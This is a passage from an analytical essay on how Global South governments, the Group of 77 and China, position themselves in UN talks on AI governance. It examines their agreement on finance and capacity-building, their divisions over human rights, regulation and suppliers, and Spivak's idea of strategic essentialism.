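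Governments disagree more about binding rules. India and the UAE endorsed a "pro-growth regulatory environment" by signing the American text. India's guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. Brazil's Senate passed a bill that imposes duties on developers, and Vietnam already has a binding law. Because these choices concern domestic law, governments can still agree on a UN text, but their differences make common obligations in that text unlikely.

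Five of the six, all but Paraguay, signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risk. The most detailed southern statement on the subject in 2026 came from China, if China counts as part of the Global South. The chair in Shanghai wanted leading companies to develop frontier models prudently, defined limits on what AI agents may decide, and people to keep control of AI at all times. The Group of 77's delegate in Geneva said nothing specific about frontier models, which is understandable because almost none of its members has a company that builds them.

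Kenya's own wishes are harder to identify, because Kenyan diplomats negotiated the Group's position on AI in 2025. Kenya keeps its options open by belonging to both the Western-led network that tests frontier AI and, according to ITEdgeNews's list, WAICO.

### Human rights at the Geneva Dialogue

The Group of 77's statement in Geneva does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, as EJIL: Talk! points out. Uruguay, whose delegate delivered it, called in its own national statement for AI "grounded in international human rights law".

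India made a similar switch. *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (Parvathaneni, 2026), a June statement by India's UN ambassador, aligned the country with the Group's remarks on the Panel. In Geneva, junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh spoke for India alone and named human rights as one of the foundations of AI governance, according to IANS (2026).

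The Group negotiates by consensus, which probably explains much of this, because a few determined members can keep a phrase out of a joint text. If 100 members wanted to mention human rights, 20 did not mind and 14 refused, the text would leave the phrase out, and readers could not tell whether anyone had asked for it.

The Group's members can also reach consensus more easily on demands on outsiders than on demands on themselves. Most would pay nothing towards finance and technology transfer, so they have little reason to object to calls for them. Human rights are mainly claims that people make against their own governments, and some of the Group's governments imprison their critics. A joint text will therefore tend to include very little about members' obligations to their own citizens, and much more about rich countries' obligations to poor ones.

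A bloc can keep human rights in its text if its members have already accepted them. The EU, speaking for 27 governments in Geneva, did mention human rights. All 27 are under the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, whereas the Group of 77 requires nothing comparable to join.

The omission of human rights is also only partial. The Group's delegate called for safeguards against discrimination and for respect for international law, which includes human rights treaties. Its members had accepted human rights as a topic for the Dialogue, and the co-chairs' summary lists their protection among the recurring themes, according to CADE. When governments prepared the sessions on safety and human rights in May, the Group of 77 asked that those sessions also keep "a clear and explicit development orientation".

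The UN General Assembly recognised development as a human right in 1986, so the Group could have combined the two subjects, but its delegate did not use that argument in Geneva.

The split over mentioning human rights does not run between North and South either. According to EJIL: Talk!, Japan and Türkiye also did not mention them. The American statement on AI opportunity ends with the values of entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law, but omits human rights. The Shanghai statement covers workers' rights and equal rights for countries, but not human rights as such. Gillwald sees international texts generally moving from human rights to softer terms like "human-centric", and the Group's "people-centred" fits that pattern.

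### Does China belong?

China belongs to the South in most UN diplomacy. It speaks with the Group of 77, sponsored the resolution on capacity-building and, with Zambia, founded a group of governments to promote it. Its companies face American export controls, so it shares other countries' interest in loosening them. For a government that wants to run a capable model on its own machines, the best one available is often Chinese.

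China has more compute than any country except the United States, though, and this affects what its diplomats ask for. In Geneva, the Chinese ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being made to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). The American draft letter makes this definition attractive, but a country that exercises this right as a customer still depends on a foreign supplier.

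The Group of 77 also asked for the capacity to develop and govern AI. Its delegate, speaking on behalf of "the Group of 77 and China", warned that governance would fail if only the countries with the greatest technological capabilities shaped it. The delegate was therefore also representing China, which is one of those countries.

China's institutional plans contain a similar tension. The Shanghai statement supports the UN's central role and expresses concern about the fragmentation of AI governance, but at the same event China launched WAICO, a separate body outside the UN system. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, so the UN's leadership did not publicly treat it as a rival. Whether it becomes one will depend partly on whether Chinese money for training and compute goes through Shanghai or through the UN.

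It seems best to treat China as the South's ally on American export controls and UN procedure, and as a supplier on questions of who owns the technology. Southern governments could then make the same demands of Beijing that they make of Washington, such as a guarantee that models already on offer will stay available. WAICO gives its members a place to try this, although China, as host, has far more to offer than the other members and could refuse.

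### Governments and their critics at home

The Group of 77 asked in Geneva for "full respect for national sovereignty, national circumstances, development priorities and policy space". A competition authority could use that policy space to regulate an American platform, and a police force could use it to put facial recognition cameras outside a mosque.

In Hyderabad in 2021, police stopped the activist S. Q. Masood in the street, told him to remove his face mask and photographed him. He took the state government to court over its use of facial recognition. Reuters reported in 2019 that the UAE had hired former American intelligence operatives, who helped it hack the phones of activists and foreign officials. The Emirati case shows that concern for sovereignty can be selective, because the government relied on foreign expertise to watch its critics.

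Many southern organisations agree with their governments' complaint about unequal power but want the response to centre on human rights. In a joint position paper available from Globethics (2026), Latin American and Caribbean groups protested that their region had been peripheral wherever governments set the rules of the digital economy, and offered their experience of work on human rights and democracy. In March, Paloma Lara Castro of the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales reminded the Dialogue's organisers that the Global Digital Compact ties cooperation on AI to human rights law (*Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

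In a joint submission, the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative, a digital rights coalition, asked organisers to anchor the Dialogue in human rights and democratic values and to give priority to the Global Majority. They evidently saw no conflict between these aims.

Governments can reply that nobody elected these organisations and that some depend on northern money. Google and Microsoft are members of the Global Network Initiative, for example, so its proposals deserve careful reading. But the reply is less convincing because some of the governments making it did not win free elections either. Independent rights groups cannot operate freely in the UAE, so the absence of domestic critics is not evidence of what people there think of surveillance. Spivak's distinction between standing in for people and portraying them applies here,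 since a delegate may be legally entitled to vote for a country and still misdescribe what its people want.

### The South as a chosen alliance

The best defence of the category is strategic essentialism, which does not require southern countries to be alike. It holds that people may act as one group for a particular purpose, provided they remember that the unity is a simplification and are open about what they want from it. The idea comes from a 1985 essay in which Spivak discussed a group of historians who were rewriting Indian history from the peasants' point of view, often as if peasants shared one consciousness. Spivak doubted that such a consciousness existed, but thought the claim could be useful as a "strategic use of positivist essentialism in a scrupulously visible political interest".

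The Group of 77 comes close to this. Its members have always known how different they are, and they formed the Group to bargain over trade. Lesotho would have little influence on a UN text by itself, but it has some as one of 134 members. On this view, the UAE's wealth does not refute the category. A critic would have to show that the alliance no longer benefits its members, or that it speaks for them on subjects where they disagree.

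| Issue | What members did in 2025 and 2026 | Does the bloc hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building and finance | Made joint demands throughout the UN talks | Yes |
| A central role for the UN | Joined the consensus on the Panel and Dialogue; Paraguay later voted against the Panel's experts | Mostly |
| Frontier risk | Endorsed safe AI together; China alone went into detail | In general terms |
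| Open models | China promotes them; India and the UAE back open and closed models | No open dispute |
| Binding rules on civilian AI | Vietnam legislated; India and the UAE endorsed "pro-growth" regulation | No |
| Human rights | Uruguay and India affirmed them separately; the joint text omits them | No |
| Washington or Beijing | At least eight members joined Pax Silica and at least 16 joined WAICO | No, though most joined neither |

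The bloc's members take a common position when they want something from outsiders, but they divide over choosing suppliers, regulating their own companies and limiting their own police. They agree on less than the phrase "the Global South's position on AI" suggests, but capacity and finance are important subjects, and few of the poorest members could raise them effectively alone.

The value of a common position also depends on results, which have been meagre so far, and bilateral offers put it under strain. If Paraguay eventually gets data centres from Washington while the UN's Global Fund remains a proposal, other governments with electricity or minerals to sell will conclude that they would do better with bilateral deals. Countries with neither, including many of the least developed countries, would then lose allies they need more than Paraguay does.

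Spivak later gave up the phrase "strategic essentialism" because people used it to justify essentialism and forgot about the strategy. "The Global South" can be misused in the same way. A government may first use the term to ask for compute and later use it to dismiss its own citizens' complaints as a northern agenda. Uruguay avoided this in Geneva by speaking for the Group on money and technology, where the support of many countries helps, and for itself on human rights.
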